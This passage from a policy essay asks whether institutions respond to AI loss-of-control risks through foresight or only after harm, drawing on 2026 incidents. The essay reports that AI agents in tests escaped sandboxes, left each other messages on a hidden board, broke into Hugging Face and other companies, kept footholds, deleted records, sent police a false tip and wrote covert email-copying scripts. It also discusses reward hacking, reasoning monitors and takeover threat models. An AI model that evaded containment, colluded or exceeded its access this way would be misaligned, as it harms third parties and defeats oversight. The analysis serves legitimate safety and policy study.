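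Britain's experience with COVID-19 shows the opposite effect. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a flu pandemic that infected up to half the population. The national plan, written in 2011, was also for flu and assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. In 2024 the official COVID-19 inquiry concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had thought much more about coping with many deaths than about preventing them through mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine.

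Cygnus tested a plan that was already five years old, so it did not create this focus on flu, but it gave hundreds of officials practice in it. Officials had also considered a coronavirus. In February 2016 a smaller exercise, Alice, simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Participants raised quarantine and contact tracing, but little followed. South Korea changed its laws on testing and tracing after a real MERS outbreak killed 38 people there in 2015, and it used those powers within weeks when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. Here a fairly small real outbreak changed an institution far more than an accurate exercise did.

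Rehearsing for one threat seems to help with another when both call for similar responses, and to mislead when they don't. An agency that had practised RAND's rogue-agent scenario would look for failing power stations. It might not react to the gradual transfer of work and authority that Hendrycks expects, because no single event would prompt an emergency meeting. Organisers could reduce this risk by varying the scenario, as RAND does, and by spending the most practice on no-regret measures.

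Exercises can also cause false alarms. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts how, on 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American air defence. Checks exposed the mistake in under six minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

### From paper to authority

Institutions need more than a written plan to turn an imagined threat into protective action. Someone must be responsible for the plan and have the money and power to carry it out. In New Orleans, the parts of the Hurricane Pam plan that someone was responsible for mostly worked, but no one was responsible for the evacuation buses.

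| Plan or practice | Who is responsible | Money | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' plans for loss of control | Nobody | For research only | None |
| CISA's playbook | CISA, for receiving and sharing reports | Existing staff | None over companies, which take part voluntarily |
| China's emergency plan | Existing emergency bodies | Existing emergency system | Broad, but with no published procedure for loss of control |
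| British government, March 2026 | The AI Security Institute, for research | Up to £27 million for alignment | Too little, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Companies' own exercises | Company leaders | Company funds | Over their own systems |

CISA's playbook is the clearest case of an exercise producing something officials can use, and it took about seven months. But it deals with a familiar kind of danger, and companies can ignore it. Companies have the people, money and authority to stop their own systems, but little power over a copy already running on someone else's computers.

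Exercises have been more useful for testing whether a planned response would suit the threat. Before RAND's exercises, an official might have planned to punish whoever launched an attack, but players discovered within an hour that this could drive away the partner they needed most. Applying such a lesson in time depends on powers that exercises cannot give officials. RAND's players wanted to shut down vulnerable systems selectively but doubted that the government could, partly because private companies, some of them abroad, make and run most of those systems.

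## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test, and over the next four months the leading American developers disclosed similar cases. Institutions that had dealt with rogue agents only in plans, laboratory tests and exercises now had to deal with real victims. Comparing what they did before and after July is a rough test of whether they act on foresight or on experience. The test is rough partly because AI systems were also improving quickly. OpenAI, for example, tightened its safeguards in response to the attack and, separately, to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

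### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. They got around both restrictions, used a shared software store to leave each other messages, and searched outside systems for answers to the test. From 11 to 13 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

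The hardest tasks seem to have led to this. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents had found the right answer days earlier but kept going because they assumed, in their written reasoning, a stricter marking scheme than the one OpenAI was using, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had about six weeks of warning. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board, but they decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the software store, and security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store. The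 rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the leaders handling the problem did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

The June decision was close to level 1 naivety, since staff saw the activity but did not recognize the hazard. The rebuild looks more like level 2. It would have been a good response to a faulty server or a human intruder with a stolen password, but it left the same agents running the same impossible tasks, and they found another way out.

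OpenAI had also anticipated misbehaving agents and built a more suitable safeguard, monitors that read the reasoning its models write down as they work. It ran these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests, even though the tests told agents to hack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of what the agents did to improve the monitors.

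### Disclosures by other companies

Other developers found similar cases once they looked.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | What its agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July to September | Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four cases, and in one deleted a business's records |
| 5 August | Meta | Hacked another company during a security test |
| 18 September | Google | Hacked three companies during a test the previous May |
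| 25 September | OpenAI | Interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites |
| October | Anthropic | Submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department and sent police a false homicide tip |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them |

Most of these cases had a mundane cause. Anthropic and Meta both traced incidents to tests in which someone mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced its first three cases nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The timing suggests that Anthropic learned vicariously from OpenAI, and much faster than the homeowners who bought flood insurance after seeing floods on television. Google disclosed its cases only after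 the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many other cases there are. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Inc. Russia, he cites at least 80 incidents in the suit and says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations its agents had entered, but that the public did not hear about most of these notifications. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

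### What existed before July, and what came after

Several governments had passed laws on advanced AI before any agent had attacked a company in this way. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents to the state. New York then passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315, which the governor signed five days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

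Since 2023 the main developers had also published safety frameworks, in which they promised to apply certain safeguards as their models became more dangerous. Companies could withdraw these promises, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

| Date | Measure | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act | Yes |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Yes |
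| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | No longer a promise |
| 24 June 2026 | India's central bank proposes kill switches for AI models in finance | Not yet; a draft |
| 6 July | Illinois' SB 315 | Yes |
| **11–13 July** | **Agents break into Hugging Face** | |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training of its newest models | No |
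| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | No |
| 25 September | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents | No |
| 28 September | OpenAI stops the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety controls | No |
| 9 October | The White House calls incident reporting mandatory | Unclear; it named no penalties |
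| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | A court will decide |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | No |

The binding laws in this list came before the attack, and the measures that came after it were mostly voluntary. This order would be surprising if governments legislated only after being hurt. Five months is a short time for a legislature, so new laws may still come. The early laws show that some governments acted on an imagined danger, and took more burdensome measures than funding research.

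Those laws fitted the danger less well, because legislators had pictured a disaster with casualties and the first serious case was a break-in that hurt nobody. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which might or might not describe what happened at OpenAI.

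### When the FTC began its inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Published accounts differ on when the inquiry began. If it began before the attack, it would be a federal example of acting early.

- Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say that the agency launched it "earlier this year".
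- The New York Post, which broke the story, said it had been running for months, as Boston 25 News' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes.
- CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates it to the summer.
- An unnamed person told the reporters of The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* that the agency took early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure.

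All four are consistent with a start in June or the first three weeks of July. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, eight days after it ended, so an inquiry that started before the disclosure could still have started after the attack. The inquiry's original subject is also unclear. The FTC has wide powers over deceptive business practices, and it had already questioned OpenAI about its security in 2023. So the attack probably did not prompt the inquiry, but there is no evidence that the FTC had rogue agents in mind when it began. The FTC sent formal demands for documents only in mid-October, after the incidents were well known.

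### The case that experience did the work

OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for this reading. Its staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the company kept testing. After the agents harmed another company, OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible, paused a type of training on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also made monitoring compulsory for tests of its strongest models. Staff who receive a severe alert must now stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", but it had missed several less obvious warnings and could have adopted most of these measures in May.

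Officials in Washington reacted in much the same way when the government's own website was involved. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted the visa applications, none of which the department processed. The next day the White House said that companies must report such incidents and repair the damage (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

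Less dramatic evidence had moved few people. Hindustan Times says researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported in December 2025 that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden network connections without permission. Seven months later, OpenAI was still running its hacking tests without monitors. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, quoted in the same article, recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only 8% more than the March peak of 10.5. Yet the reaction was far greater in the summer, after one dramatic attack on a named company. This is roughly what Birkland's theory of focusing events predicts.

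Still, if organizations learned from experience, they learned unevenly. The company that had been hurt or embarrassed learned the most, especially about the particular failure that had embarrassed it. Nineteen of Anthropic's 20 visa applications date from August, after the company had announced its review of past tests. The British institute's agents broke out of bounds one week after OpenAI's disclosure.

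### What earlier foresight supplied

By 29 July, eight days after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had brought in experienced investigators from the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Redwood studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Both groups existed because some people had expected this kind of problem. The two groups published their findings on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure. If nobody had prepared, OpenAI or a government would first have had to train people to interpret the written reasoning of hundreds of agents.

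The concepts needed to explain the attack also existed before it. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and gave the boat-racing game from 2016 as an example. In September, a United Nations scientific panel on AI presented its first report, which treated loss of control as a practical threshold instead of a science-fiction scenario. Before the attack, India's central bank had issued draft guidance, dated 24 June, that would have banks classify AI models partly by how independently they can act, and keep the ability to override or switch them off.

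The new AI laws are a weaker part of this argument. Bonta's suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a continuing threat to public safety, and eight other state attorneys general had already sued under consumer-protection law, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports. The FTC is also relying on its ordinary powers. Legislators wrote these older laws in response to fraud and dishonest advertising, long before AI agents existed. General laws may suit an unfamiliar threat better than specific ones because they do not require anyone to have foreseen the harm correctly.

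Everything that foresight supplied here, except the Indian draft and the unused monitors, came into use after the break-in. That fits the modest conclusion that foresight speeds up learning after the first harm, but not the claim that it lets institutions learn without that harm. Thirty-six days is fast for an accident investigation but slow against an attack that took two and a half days.

### Competition and politics

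Neither experience nor foresight explains why the responses went no further. The day after the accord, the FTC's chairman had not joined any new regulator and companies had no new legal duties. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Earlier in September, President Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and in a later post he promised to "only encourage AI". He has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks the United States must stay ahead of China.

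On 4 October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first formal meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The White House had called reporting mandatory, but eight days later MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) described the task force as still considering a reporting requirement.

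Public opinion does not seem to be limiting government action on AI. In a poll that CBS News cites, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. As with disaster preparedness, voters may support a policy without punishing politicians who neglect it.

Companies face a similar limit. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would begin training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also wants laws that would let regulators block dangerous models. But Amodei wrote in his essay that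 pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

According to Mathur, leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one. A six-month pause would erase the entire lead over the American rival and at least half of the lead over the Chinese one. On these figures, companies can delay for weeks and stay ahead, and their actual delays have lasted weeks.

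The delay may also have done Anthropic little commercial harm. OpenAI had already held back a model in September, so Anthropic was less likely to fall behind. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that they rose when Amodei announced the delay. With lawsuits and subpoenas across the industry, investors might reasonably prefer a cautious company. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules can be interpreted in the same two ways, because a rule that binds everyone makes the world safer if it works and also spares a company from slowing down alone.

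Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, which he presents as a proactive step. That counts somewhat against the view that experience led to it. He was also worried about the pace of AI before July. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But in the months before the attack his company dropped a pledge to pause, and in the months after it he called for a slower industry and delayed a model. His foresight was much the same in both periods, so something else must explain the change in what he did.

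Competition alone cannot explain the change either, since it was just as fierce in the spring, when it discouraged delay. The incidents probably changed what competition rewarded. Before July, a developer that delayed a model mostly fell behind. Afterwards, it could also avoid a lawsuit, reassure investors and expect its rivals to delay too. If so, institutions moved when they did because of experience, and competition and politics determined how far they went. Foresight explains why the investigation was quick and competent, but much less about why anyone acted on its findings.

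### Whether the first encounters were survivable

Hugging Face survived easily. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, a Czech account of California's suit, reports about 700 agents, 17,600 hostile actions and two weeks of repairs. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. In late September its chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered this the most serious case the company had seen, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). In terms of the worked example of an institution that gets a second attempt, Hugging Face's chance of surviving the first failure was close to 1.

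OpenAI's success in ending the attack does not show that people could stop agents that resisted being shut down, just as a bettong can survive meeting a well-fed fox without having learned to escape a hungry one. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, and OpenAI ended the attack partly by stopping the tests. The agents did keep some of the access they gained. One set up a base for future attacks in an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and others kept hijacked Hugging Face servers reporting back to them. But OpenAI's account does not describe any attempt to stop people from shutting the agents down.

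Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, presses this point in a series of public lectures from November 2026. He argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but lacked two main steps, treating people as obstacles and aiming for complete control. In 2022 he had argued that researchers could learn from lesser failures before the first one that mattered. The attack is a good example of such a failure, but he does not find it reassuring. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, with roughly even odds if developers build as fast as they can. He admits that no model or set of comparable cases supports a precise number.

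He argues that developers should probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and the institutions to stop when they need to. He uses an experience as evidence, but his argument depends on foresight, because people would have to prepare for the two missing steps, which they have never seen, as well as for the steps they have. Most of the measures since July address problems that have already occurred, such as leaking test machines, messages between agents and slow alerts. The delay at Anthropic and the waiting period before new models do research go beyond those problems.

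That same month, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He pointed out that OpenAI had failed to contain the agents and had also lost control of part of its own computing infrastructure. He thinks similar events are possible in financial markets. Some American banks have reportedly begun to limit what their own agents can reach, which would mean they are preparing for a harm that has not yet occurred in their industry. Russell also asks when somebody should have known that the agents had got out. Eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI staff to discover it.

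There are signs of learning since then. In the November email case, the scripts never ran, and OpenAI published the episode within weeks. But OpenAI suspects that the behaviour grew out of training meant to protect models from prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. If so, a fix for one danger helped to cause another, and institutions that learn by patching the last failure are likely to see more such side effects.

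### What evidence is missing

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI's report is unusually frank, but OpenAI chose what to include. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists matters the company had still not disclosed. OpenAI has since agreed to give METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to internal systems. Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or trade secrets. The California suit could bring out more evidence, though its claims are still allegations.

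It would also help to know how many attempts the safeguards have stopped. Successful prevention leaves little evidence, as with the controls on CFCs. OpenAI found that agents on the same test were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software its customers' models use. This result is promising, but it comes from one test, which the company designed after the attack and ran itself.

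A better measure would be how often agents exceed their instructions, counted the same way before and after July. The British institute's count of 10 runs out of 122 covers a single exercise, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counts only the incidents people report, and reporting probably rises with publicity. Several of the new commitments are too recent to judge. On 3 December the companies in the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Clayton's task force should deliver its recommendations by about mid-February.
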